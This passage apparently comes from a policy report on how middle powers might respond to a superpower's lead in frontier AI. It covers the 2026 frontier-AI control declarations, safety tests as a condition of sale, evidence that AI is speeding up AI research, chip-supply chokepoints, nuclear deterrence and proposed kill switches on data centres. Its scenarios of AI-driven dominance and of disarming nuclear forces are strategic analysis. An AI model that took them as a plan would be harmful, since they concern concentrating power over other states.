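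The text, which the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives in full, makes three requests:

- Companies should have transparent safety procedures, with mandatory tests before release and enough access for independent evaluators.
- Governments should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and help countries in every region to get expert advice.
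- United Nations members should "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI reaches agreed levels of capability.

Støre compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The comparison is ambitious, because the agency sends inspectors into countries that have agreed to admit them, while the Call only asks governments to explore the idea. The Call does not ask anyone to slow down, as The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* pointed out. It is not binding and leaves the levels of capability for later negotiation, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

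The launch list has 22 names, from 20 countries and the European Commission. They include the leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa and Spain, and the foreign ministers of Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later and named the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India as absent. South Korea and New Zealand are not on the launch list either.

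The 20 countries have about 15% of world GDP and 6% of world population, so they could not bring the prevention agreement into force even if they all signed it. If the Commission's signature counted for the whole EU, the shares would rise to about 25% and 9%. Signing a request for safety tests is also much easier than joining an embargo against the United States.

On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron hosted a follow-up, the Paris Call. France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed it, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The participation of companies that build frontier models was an important step beyond the September text. In the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories promise to create a common framework for evaluating frontier models, make a collection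 of non-sensitive test results public, and comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise.

The Paris Call has no shared limits on risk, and neither Google nor Meta signed it, as Stanciuc reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting, but neither the United States nor China signed. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the text is too weak. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists verification among the areas that need immediate results, while the Canadian version leaves it out. This may be only a drafting change, but no agreement to stop the race could work without verification.

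Britain and Norway signed a statement on 12 November. They will explore cooperation on computing infrastructure, military AI, and the testing of advanced models by Britain's AI Security Institute and its Norwegian counterpart. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states that it creates no rights or obligations under international or domestic law. Its main value is the practical work on testing, because governments that want to check each other's AI will need people who know how to test it.

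Britain may do more in 2027, when it chairs the G20. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to make AI a priority of the presidency and broker a global agreement on it. Japan is more cautious. Prime Minister Takaichi supported technical cooperation at the Paris meeting but said that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Both superpowers belong to the G20, so Britain will probably have to settle for a text weak enough for them to sign.

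### Safety tests as a condition of sale

Middle powers can set rules for their own markets without a treaty. They could ban the sale of a frontier model until independent experts had tested it. This would be a much milder version of the import restrictions in the prevention agreement, because American and Chinese companies could still sell any model that passed.

Suppose an AI company earns $60 billion a year, a quarter of it in countries that require tests. Losing access to those countries would cost it $15 billion a year, while a month's delay for testing would cost at most $1.25 billion, so the company would almost certainly take the tests. The threat of exclusion would be weaker if the company could pass only by giving up a model that it expected to earn far more elsewhere.

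The EU already has many of the legal powers that joint control would require. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable models on the European market to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover and order it to withdraw a model. Unlike the Call for Control and the Paris Call, the Act is binding law. But it does not require a developer to get approval before every release, so the Commission might act only after a dangerous model is on sale, which may be too late.

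Matthias Spielkamp, head of the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, would rather use laws like this than wait for a new global agreement. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argues that negotiating one would take years while the companies carried on. He thinks the EU and the United States could stop reckless behaviour quickly by enforcing existing AI and hacking laws, with billions in fines or prison sentences for executives. He is right that enforcement would be faster, but the EU would have to be willing to punish American companies while it depends on American technology and protection.

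Strict rules would also cause problems at home. European governments complained when Washington cut off Fable 5 in June, and they might find it hard to explain to hospitals and businesses why they were now blocking a similar model themselves. If several countries accepted the same test results, companies would face less delay and find it harder to play one market off against another. The Paris Call's signatories have promised a common framework that could make this shared acceptance possible if they finish it.

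But market rules only affect models that someone wants to sell. The AI Act does not cover systems built exclusively for military or national-security use, and an American company could use a new model internally for months before offering it to Europeans. If that model could automate AI research, the dangerous part of the race could happen before any European regulator had a product to test.

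## Would a lead in AI become power over every other state?

An American company that kept a powerful model for its own research would have a lead that no foreign regulator could see. How much middle powers should fear such a lead depends on two claims that are often treated as one. The first is that a lead in AI grows, because better AI speeds up AI research. The second is that a lead in AI turns into economic and military power over other states. Amadori and colleagues' model assumes both. But a country far ahead in AI could still have to wait for factories before it could use its lead, and a lead that never grew might be enough to break into a rival's computers.

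### How a lead grows, and how copying limits it

Suppose two countries measure their AI by how much research it can do. The leader starts at 2 and the follower at 1, and the ratio stays at 2 to 1 as long as both double every four months.

Now suppose the leader's AI starts to speed up the leader's own research, so that the leader's doubling time falls from four months to two while the follower's stays at four. The leader doubles six times in the year and the follower three times, which leaves them at 128 and 8, a ratio of 16 to 1. The table also shows a follower that does no research of its own but gets everything the leader had four months earlier.

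| Month | Leader | Follower working alone | Leader's advantage | Follower copying four months late | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 to 1 | 1 | 2 to 1 |
| 4 | 8 | 2 | 4 to 1 | 2 | 4 to 1 |
| 8 | 32 | 4 | 8 to 1 | 8 | 4 to 1 |
| 12 | 128 | 8 | 16 to 1 | 32 | 4 to 1 |

The copier falls further behind while the leader speeds up, but the gap then stops growing. To keep the original ratio of 2 to 1, the copier would have to cut its delay to two months.

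Followers can copy the leader by learning from what it publishes. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) gives the example of OpenAI's o1, a model that works through a problem step by step before answering. The announcement alone, with a graph showing that more computation produced better answers, made such models much easier to reproduce. Followers can also train on a commercial model's answers, steal its weights, or wait for someone to publish an open-weight model that is nearly as good.

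Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the frontier by about three months on average. Britain's AI Security Institute put the gap at four to eight months that December. The same lag leaves a follower further behind when progress is faster. If the leader's AI capability doubles every four months, a three-month lag gives it an advantage of 1.7 to 1, and an eight-month lag gives it 4 to 1. If capability doubles every two months, the same lags give it 2.8 to 1 and 16 to 1. The estimates are also a year old and are weak evidence about models that companies keep to themselves.

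The most sensitive models are becoming harder to copy. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, in November 2026 OpenAI offered GPT-6 Cyber only to approved security customers. The model had found 81 previously unknown serious flaws in the Firefox browser during testing. In the same week, Anthropic overtook Google at the top of a widely used ranking of models, and the Chinese company Baidu published the weights of a cheaper model. First place changes hands often, but competition between Anthropic and Google does not bring Canada or Japan closer to the frontier.

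Espionage may become harder too. A reader commenting on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, as reposted on the forum LessWrong, argues that leaks would nearly stop once AI systems did the research, because no humans would hold the important secrets. There would be nobody to bribe or hire away, and a human spy could not get a job at a company staffed by software. This is plausible for a fully automated laboratory, which does not exist yet.

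### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

In September 2026, Anthropic rated its Claude models as leading 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026), up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and none of the work counted as fully autonomous (EconoTimes, *Claude Rated "Lead" for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous*, 2026). The investor Ben Horowitz said that AI still failed to meet four conditions for building its own improved successors.

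Handing more of the work to AI does not necessarily make the whole process much faster. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but did not yet estimate that AI had doubled its speed.

A later outside study found a larger change. From 12 August to 29 October, METR, a Berkeley non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, examined Anthropic's internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed its staff. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported METR's conclusion that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times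 the earlier pace. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though with much uncertainty, and did not think faster growth in computing power explained it.

The August and November findings can both be right because they use different baselines. Anthropic compared its research with what it would have been without AI, while METR compared recent progress with progress between March 2024 and October 2025. METR warned that progress may have been unusually slow in part of that earlier period, and that the tests cover tasks that are easy to check, which could exaggerate the improvement.

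Readers also have to take much on trust, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that explaining what drives the speed-up could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. He may be right, but withholding the evidence makes it harder for middle powers to judge how fast the leader is moving.

METR's central estimate is close to the halved doubling time in the worked example, but the example also assumed that the follower's pace stayed the same. If other developers, including Chinese ones, get the same boost from their own models, the ratio stays at 2 to 1. METR's study covered only Anthropic, so while it is evidence that AI progress can accelerate, it doesn't show that the gap between countries is growing.

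### Will the acceleration feed on itself?

A speed-up might also happen once and then stop. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes this from sustained acceleration using a "reproduction number", as epidemiologists do for outbreaks. If the number is 0.8, an improvement worth one point helps researchers find another 0.8 points in the next round of development, then 0.64, and so on, until the gains die out at a total of five points. If the number is 1.2, the gains grow each round. Progress can be rapid even when the number is below one, and the number can pass one before anybody notices an acceleration.

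In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) try to estimate how close AI is to a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress keeps speeding up even if the supply of researchers and chips stays fixed. They show that even fully automating AI research would not guarantee this, because each new idea may be harder to find than the last.

Their calculation has three steps:

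- In recent years, research effort and the efficiency of AI algorithms have both roughly tripled each year. At that rate of return, research effort must double for efficiency to double without slowing down.
- Doubling the efficiency of the algorithms raises a model by about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score.
- Those 4.5 points must therefore make research about twice as productive, which means a gain of about 15% per point.

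Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Anthropic engineers have reported a fourfold gain in productivity from using AI. That is about 9% per point, compounded, which is well below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make the gain per point even lower, but they also think it is rising.

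This result is less comforting than it looks, because it assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, and one of the newer estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite is ten times. If that estimate is right and the rest of the calculation stays the same, the threshold falls to about 7% per point, and a gain of 9% would be enough. But research effort may also have grown much faster lately, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing devoted to running AI coders had grown a hundredfold in six months. Two members of the Cunningham team, writing for METR (2026), call the calculation "very loose" and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

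### What could slow the loop down

People are one bottleneck. Claude now writes code faster than Anthropic's staff can review it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. If writing code took half of a project's time and AI made it instant, the project would go only twice as fast until the other work sped up too.

Computing power is another bottleneck. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. Even a million AI researchers would have to wait for chips to test their ideas. Many of the best recent algorithms also work well only at very large scale. The bottleneck slows the leader, but it hurts followers more, because a country that stole the leader's algorithms would still lack the machines to use them.

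Some improvements are also inherently limited. If a program already uses half of a chip's potential, AI can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce "growth spurts", in which progress is rapid until it reaches a part of the work that AI does badly.

In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord examines how the time each cycle of the feedback loop takes limits AI progress. Suppose the first generation of AI takes six months to develop, the second three months, the third six weeks, and so on. An infinite number of generations would then fit into one year. If no generation can take less than a month, progress settles at one generation a month, which is extremely fast but gives followers a target. Ord concludes that infinite runaway growth is harder to achieve than recent economic models imply, though growth could still be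 faster than exponential.

The first claim is already partly true. AI is speeding up AI research in at least one leading company, but there is no good evidence yet that the acceleration sustains itself or has widened one country's lead over another.

### Could one country outgrow the world?

An AI lead could in theory give a country dominance without fighting. Forethought's essay on outgrowing the world starts from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the work people do, including physical work through robots. At present a country cannot quickly turn extra wealth into extra workers. With AGI it could, by building more robots and data centres, which would produce more wealth to build still more of them.

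Growth would then speed up as an economy got bigger. Suppose an economy of size 2 grows by 10% a year and an economy of size 1 by 5%. A year later, the larger has reached 2.2 and is growing by 11%, while the smaller has reached 1.05 and is growing by 5.25%. The gap widens every year even though both follow the same rule, and eventually the larger economy produces nearly everything in the world.

The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If all other countries traded freely with each other, it would need more than half to outgrow them. Forethought thinks it could reach that share, because Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a similar rise in the ratio of American output to the rest of the world's would take the US share to about 70%. But Britain's rise took generations, which gave other countries time to industrialise.

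The United States would also need things that only other countries make, such as ASML's chipmaking machines. Forethought imagines that a sudden end to trade might at first cut everyone's output to a third of its previous level. The United States might accept this if its economy could recover within months and then move permanently ahead of the others, or it could reduce its dependence gradually. Even a credible threat to stop trading would help it get better terms.

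Forethought finds one objection most convincing: other countries could copy the leader. Most of the world's factories are outside the United States, so an American AI might teach workers in a German factory to build better robots, which would then build the next generation in Germany. To outgrow Germany, the United States would have to stop its companies from selling this kind of help, which would cost them a great deal of money.

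Forethought doubts that the United States is united enough to do this, except perhaps after a coup by a small group. The suspension of Claude Fable 5 shows how quickly Washington can block sales, but it lasted only 18 days, which supports Forethought's point.

A bloc is more likely than a single country to succeed. The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output, so they could outgrow China and other authoritarian states by keeping AGI among themselves. A middle power inside the bloc would do very well for a while. But Forethought also imagines 100 people of equal wealth, 51 of whom join together and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. Similarly, an ally that helps to shut out China could be shut out next by the bloc's strongest members, unless something prevents it.

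A temporary lead could also become permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that used a few years of superiority to claim most of the solar system's energy might never lose its lead. For now this is very speculative, and it depends on other countries doing nothing to stop it.

### Factories, electricity and tests

All of this takes physical equipment, which takes time to build. Forethought considers an AI company that starts with $1 trillion of factories, robots and machines, when the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. To overtake everyone else within nine months, the company would have to double its equipment every month, since nine doublings turn $1 trillion into $512 trillion. But Forethought estimates that, soon after AGI arrived, equipment would take about a year to double. At that rate the company would need almost nine years, even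 if everyone else's equipment didn't grow. A country would start with far more than $1 trillion, but it would face the same delays. Forethought has since added that rapid improvement in AI software could shorten the doubling time.

Electricity, water and skilled workers may also run short. In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) expect a country's AI capability to follow an S-shaped curve, growing quickly at first and then slowing as the scarcest resource runs out. A country with plenty of chips may be unable to power or cool them. The curve is an assumption of their model, and foreign suppliers could postpone the slowdown. Still, local opposition to data centres is already a constraint. It led developers to cancel at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026, according to The Economist, which Cunningham and colleagues cite.

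Building military power involves similar delays. Sceptics cited in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* point out that even the most brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production. Suppose a new air-defence system takes four years to design, three to test and three to mass-produce. An AI that designed it overnight would cut the total from ten years to six. AI could also shorten testing with simulations and manufacturing with robots, but a government would take a serious risk if it relied for its survival on a weapon that had never been tested against a real missile.

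Cyber operations are the important exception. Cunningham and colleagues expect progress to accelerate first in narrow abilities, such as coding and mathematics, where a computer can quickly check whether an answer works, and later in the broader abilities that most of the economy needs. Hacking is a narrow ability in this sense, because the attacker soon finds out whether a break-in worked. It also requires no new factories. A superpower could therefore gain the ability to disable a middle power's banks, ports and power grid years before its economy had outgrown other countries' economies.

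### What each answer means for middle powers

If followers stay within a few months of the leader, the view that middle powers need only secure access to AI looks best. No superpower gains lasting control, models nearly as good as the leader's remain available, and middle powers can concentrate on using them. A joint frontier laboratory would be expensive insurance, and the Vassal's Wager would be unnecessary because there would be no final winner to depend on.

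If the lead grows but limits on factories and electricity keep it from quickly becoming dominance, the leader will still need what middle powers make for several years. They could use that time to bargain for access and build up the industries that AI needs. A frontier project would be a much worse bet than its $456 billion budget suggests, because that budget assumes the frontier moves at roughly today's pace. A coalition for restraint could react to a visible industrial build-up, but some of its members would be getting rich from supplying it.

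If the lead grows and quickly turns into power, Amadori and colleagues are largely right. Access agreements would lose their value when middle powers needed them most, and a laboratory that started late could not catch up. Of the four views, only restraint would address the source of the problem, but states would have to adopt it before the acceleration, when the evidence for restraint was still weak.

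For the economy as a whole, the evidence to late 2026 best fits the middle case. For cyber operations, the evidence is closer to the last case, so access to the strongest defensive models is urgent regardless of economic growth.

### Telling the cases apart

*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that existing evidence is not good enough to forecast automated AI research. Most of that evidence comes from what companies choose to publish, and CSET warns that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

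| Measurement | Warning sign | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in research productivity for each point on the Epoch index | More than about 15%, or 7% if algorithms are improving tenfold a year | About 9%, probably an overestimate |
| Share of AI research done with no human in charge | A rapid rise in one country only | None at Anthropic in September 2026 |
| Time that others need to match the leader's best model | No shorter, or longer, while the leader speeds up | Three to eight months for open-weight models in late 2025 |
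| Time for robots and factories to double | Months instead of years | About a year soon after AGI, in Forethought's estimate |
| The leading country's share of world output | More than half | About a quarter for the United States |

Companies hold the data for the first two rows. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI workers, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Middle powers could require some of these figures as a condition of sale, as the EU already does with safety tests, and have their own institutes check them in confidence so that competitors couldn't use them to guide their own research.

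The lag is easier to measure from outside, because anyone can test a published model. But governments should compare that model with the best one the leader uses internally, not just the best one on sale, and this would require the leader's cooperation. Factories and power stations are the hardest to hide, because satellites could see the construction if a country's industry were doubling every few months.

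## Can a middle power deter a superpower?

Detecting a superpower's lead in AI does a middle power little good unless it can also discourage the superpower from using that lead. Deterrence means persuading another state not to do something by threatening to punish it if it does. The threat needs a clear line, so that both sides know what would trigger the punishment. The state making the threat must be able to carry it out, and the other state must believe that the threatening state would do so even if it suffered heavy losses as a result.

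A middle power may want to deter three different acts: an attack on its territory, a cutoff of the foreign AI it depends on, and the development of superintelligence. A threat that works against one may be useless against another. Joint trade sanctions might also deter some of these acts and not others, but some middle powers already have more direct means of deterrence of their own.

### Withholding chips and the machines that make them

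ASML is the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which TSMC, in Taiwan, uses to manufacture the processors Nvidia designs. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to those processors fast enough to keep them busy. Samsung also manufactures advanced processors.

Governments can order a halt by refusing export licences, but in the best-known case a middle power closed this chokepoint as a favour to a superpower. In 2019 the Dutch government blocked ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China at the last minute, under heavy American pressure, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

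Some supply cutoffs would take effect faster than others. If TSMC or SK Hynix stopped deliveries, American companies would run short of new chips within months. If ASML stopped, they might not feel the effect for a year or more, because a factory needs time to install a new machine and start production. ASML could shorten that delay by also refusing to maintain the machines already in use, which need spare parts and software updates.

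An embargo would stop only new chips, and American laboratories would keep all the machines they already have. Sales of AI computing power double about every nine months, so the next nine months of sales will roughly equal everything sold so far. Nine months into a complete cut-off, the United States would have half the computing power it would otherwise have had, and after eighteen months it would have a quarter. That is a serious delay, but an embargo on the United States alone would also help China.

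The United States could retaliate by blocking exports of ASML's EUV light sources, which come from Cymer, a San Diego company that ASML bought in 2013. ASML would then be unable to build EUV machines for anyone, including the factories that supply Nvidia. The United States cannot force ASML to sell to it, but it can stop ASML from supplying anyone else. This weakens Forethought's proposed threat to supply China instead more than it weakens a plain embargo.

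Congress is considering a bill that would widen American control over chipmaking exports. The MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in April 2026, would give the Netherlands, Japan and other suppliers 150 days to match American restrictions on Chinese chipmakers. If they refused, the Commerce Department could extend American jurisdiction to foreign machines that contain American technology. In November the Dutch government formally rejected the bill, citing sovereignty and the economic risks for ASML (IO+, *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls*, 2026). It called the bill's reach unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). Objecting to a bill is a much milder step than stopping deliveries to a factory in Arizona.

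The threat is least credible from the countries that could carry it out fastest. Taiwan relies on American weapons and possible American intervention to deter China, so cutting off Nvidia would be reckless. South Korea hosts American troops and faces a nuclear-armed North Korea. The Netherlands is in less immediate danger, but it depends on NATO, and the measure it could use would take the longest to have an effect.

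A threat to withhold supplies is most convincing as a response to a specific act. An order like the one that suspended Claude Fable 5 is easy to identify, and a middle power could respond proportionately by withholding new machines until access is restored. Work towards superintelligence has no such clear starting point, and a superpower that thought it was close to winning would probably accept the delay caused by losing supplies.

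### How fast the leverage wears out

Stanford FSI calls this kind of leverage a depreciating asset, because a country may be able to use it, or even threaten to, only once before others find different suppliers. Japan tried using such leverage in 2019, when it tightened controls on exports of three chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. South Korea found other suppliers and expanded its own production, and it continued both after Japan lifted the controls in 2023.

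ASML's machines are much harder to replace than chemicals. In autumn 2026 the Chinese start-up Langdao Silex showed a prototype EUV light source and promised a commercial version in three to five years. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports that experts doubt China can build a viable EUV machine within a decade. The start-up says its source produces just over 15 watts. ASML has used 250-watt sources in mass production since 2018 and is aiming for 1,000 watts, according to Soha's *Trung Quốc công bố "Trái tim" của máy quang khắc EUV*, a Vietnamese report.

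Even the 15-watt figure may overstate what the prototype can do. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* notes that the company displayed the prototype without switching it on. The company also seems to have measured the light where it is produced, whereas ASML measures the light that remains after mirrors have collected it. And a light source is only one part of an EUV lithography machine, for which ASML needs more than 800 suppliers.

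If the doubters are right, this chokepoint will last at least 17 years from its first use against China. That is far longer than the "few years" in which pessimists about middle powers expect a superpower to build its own supply chain, though AI that speeds up engineering could shorten the 17 years.

But China's chipmakers got round the ban without copying the machine. They bought older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which the ban did not cover, and exposed each wafer several times to get finer circuits. IO+ reports that they spent more than $13 billion on DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026. More than 300 are thought to be running in China. The method costs more and wastes more chips, but Huawei makes its Ascend AI chips this way.

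China is now replacing the older machines too. In July 2026 it began producing its own version of the more advanced type of DUV machine, initially for limited commercial use, according to *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026). Soha reports that Bernstein Research expects Chinese suppliers' share of their home market for all chipmaking equipment to rise from 28% in 2026 to 52% in 2028. The Dutch therefore have much less to threaten China with than they did in 2019.

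The United States is instead bringing foreign suppliers onto its own territory. TSMC started volume production at its first Arizona factory in late 2024 and has pledged to invest $165 billion there. The United States also has its own maker of high-bandwidth memory, Micron. The Arizona factory still needs ASML's machines and Taiwanese expertise, but a Taiwanese export ban cannot stop its output, and Washington could take it over in an emergency. Taiwan's leverage over the United States is therefore probably weakening faster than the Netherlands'.

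### What nuclear weapons protect

Nuclear weapons pass all three tests for deterring an invasion. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon explains that these weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has a population 7% the size of America's and a tiny economy, yet its weapons make it quite safe from invasion. Before 1945, a country like that would have needed a great power to protect it.

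Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so how much a side cares about the outcome can matter more than its strength. A British government defending its country's existence would probably outbid a superpower that merely wanted to control Britain. On this argument, even a huge lead in AI would not make it safe to invade a nuclear-armed state.

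The same weapons are nearly useless against AI development because, as Amadori and colleagues argue, it has no clear red line. If a foreign laboratory's best model improves by 5% a month, no single month's change would justify killing millions of people. The Modern War Institute adds that governments may take time to recognise superintelligence after it exists, so there might be no moment when Britain could say that America had crossed the line.

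French doctrine allows for a single warning strike before a larger one, but even the warning strike would be a nuclear attack on a country with thousands of warheads. An American president would be right to doubt that France would risk its own destruction over an AI training run.

A superpower could also get its way without giving a nuclear state a reason to fire. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on AI and deterrence, describes "salami-slicing", in which the stronger state demands one concession at a time and wears its rival down with deniable cyberattacks. Each step is too small to justify a nuclear war, but the stronger state risks misjudging when its rival will stop giving way. North Korea has kept its territory but remains under sanctions despite its nuclear weapons.

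Britain would also struggle to sustain a nuclear threat against the United States, because its submarines carry Trident missiles from a shared stock that the Americans maintain in Georgia. Without that maintenance, the threat would weaken as the missiles aged. France makes its own missiles. Canada, Germany, Japan, Australia and South Korea have no nuclear weapons and rely on American protection. The strategist Lawrence Freedman writes that neither Britain nor France has embraced the idea of replacing the United States as Europe's protector.

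### Could AI disarm a nuclear state?

A country's weapons protect it from invasion only as long as they would survive an attack. Winter-Levy and Lalwani told Luisa Rodriguez that if AI made such weapons vulnerable, the AI's owner could gain an unrivalled ability to threaten and dominate others.

Fearon thinks an attacker is unlikely to escape retaliation. It would have to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces before they could fire, or stop nearly everything they fired. To disarm a large arsenal, it would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores almost at once, in an operation with thousands of steps that nobody could rehearse. If 1,000 steps each had a 99.9% chance of working and all of them had to work, the attack would succeed only 37% of the time. Better AI might raise these odds, but the attacker could not test its estimate of them.

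The defender would also respond. It could build decoys, further isolate its command systems from outside networks, choose its plans by tossing a coin, or move its submarines into large lakes that anti-submarine forces cannot reach. If missile defences became nearly perfect, it could smuggle bombs into the attacker's cities. Fearon accepts that this competition would itself be expensive and dangerous, but he expects enough weapons to survive.

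Pimpale (2026) gives the strongest reply in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, arguing that disarming a nuclear power has always been possible but too expensive, and that AI could make it affordable. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defence loses the competition. If AI does most of the design and engineering and the interceptor's cost falls to $100,000, the defence wins, because a rival without equally good AI still pays $1 million per missile.

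This example needs costs to fall a hundredfold, but Pimpale forecasts only about a tenfold fall by the mid-2030s, which would make the interceptor as expensive as the missile. That might be enough against a middle power, because the United States has an economy nearly eight times the size of Britain's and could win by spending more.

#### Finding submarines

Pimpale expects a large fleet of radar satellites to detect the faint wakes that moving submarines can leave on the surface. The United States plans to launch the first satellite of a radar constellation in 2028. Laser satellites might find even stationary submarines as deep as 200 metres in clear weather, and underwater drones could then follow them.

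The Modern War Institute replies that AI would help navies hide submarines as well as find them. A navy could send out underwater drones that behaved like its missile submarines, so an attacker would have to track dozens of targets to be sure of following a real submarine. This seems a promising defence if the decoys are convincing enough, but a superpower with better AI might learn to distinguish them from the submarines.

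#### Stopping missiles

Pimpale imagines tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. At any moment most of them would be over the wrong part of the world, so *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* estimates that America would need more than 1,600 to be sure of destroying a single North Korean Hwasong-18 missile. Pimpale's comparison of one interceptor with one missile therefore greatly understates the cost of defence.

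A space-based missile defence that would be hopeless against Russia could still threaten the deterrent of a country with one submarine on patrol. Britain said in 2010 that each of its missile submarines would carry no more than eight missiles. Stopping eight missiles like North Korea's Hwasong-18, launched together, would take about 12,800 interceptors. At $1 million each, they would cost $12.8 billion, roughly the price of one new American aircraft carrier. Missiles that climb faster would require many times more interceptors, and the interceptors would need replacing as their orbits decayed.

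#### Disabling command systems

The case for disarmament by hacking is the weakest of the three. Pimpale himself thinks an attacker probably could not hack early-warning systems outright, though AI might help confuse or delay them. Fearon adds that blocking a country's communications would work only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. Britain also has a safeguard that no hacker can reach, a sealed, handwritten letter aboard each missile submarine in which the prime minister tells the commander what to do if an attack has destroyed the government.

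#### What this means for Britain and France

Fearon's argument is persuasive for Russia and China, which have many kinds of launcher spread over huge territories. It is less persuasive for Britain and France. Pimpale points out that neither has mobile missile launchers on land. Britain relies entirely on submarines, while France can also launch nuclear missiles from aircraft. An attacker would need far fewer than a thousand steps to find the British submarine on patrol and destroy the others in port.

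Many of Fearon's countermeasures would also be slow or politically unrealistic for middle powers. Britain began building its next missile submarines in 2016 and expects the first to enter service in the early 2030s. It has no lake comparable to Superior or Baikal, and no British government is likely to hide nuclear bombs in American ports.

Deterrence could survive even so, because Britain only needs to leave an attacker unsure of finding the submarine. An attacker that was 95% sure would still face a 5% chance of losing several of its largest cities, a terrible risk for any leader who could get what he wanted by other means. The weapons would probably continue to deter invasion while doing less and less to prevent other kinds of pressure.

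*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* concludes that nuclear weapons mainly give a country time, and that a country without AI of its own cannot use that time to improve its defences. This makes access to advanced AI part of nuclear policy. If Britain could use American or French AI to design decoys and hide its submarines, it might keep up. If it lost access, its deterrent could become obsolete even while the submarines still worked.

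### Shutdown rights over data centres

Forethought suggests a deterrent stronger than a chip embargo but short of a nuclear strike. Allies would keep supplying chips to the United States in return for access to its AI, and would also get "kill switches" on American data centres. If Washington withdrew access, the allies could destroy the data centres.

Allies can stop supplying chips today, but once America has superintelligence it may no longer need their chips. The switches would still work then, so they could preserve the bargain after the allies had lost their other leverage. Forethought regards the switches as a proposal for a late stage, when governments take superintelligence much more seriously than they do now.

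It credits the idea to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose Plan A proposes a similar arrangement between the United States and China. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that the two countries would jointly control the supply of new chips and put all chips in data centres that both could inspect. Each could destroy the other's computing power, but would lose its own in return. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* calls this Mutually Assured Compute Destruction. It resembles Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states would threaten to sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance, except that under Plan A both sides would agree to the threat in advance.

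#### What would make the threat credible

The switch would have to cover nearly all of America's computing power. The United States has about 72% of the world's AI computing capacity, so if even a tenth of that were in secret sites, it would equal nearly three-quarters of China's total. Inspectors would need to track chips from the factory onwards to make sure none ended up in secret sites, where the switch would not work.

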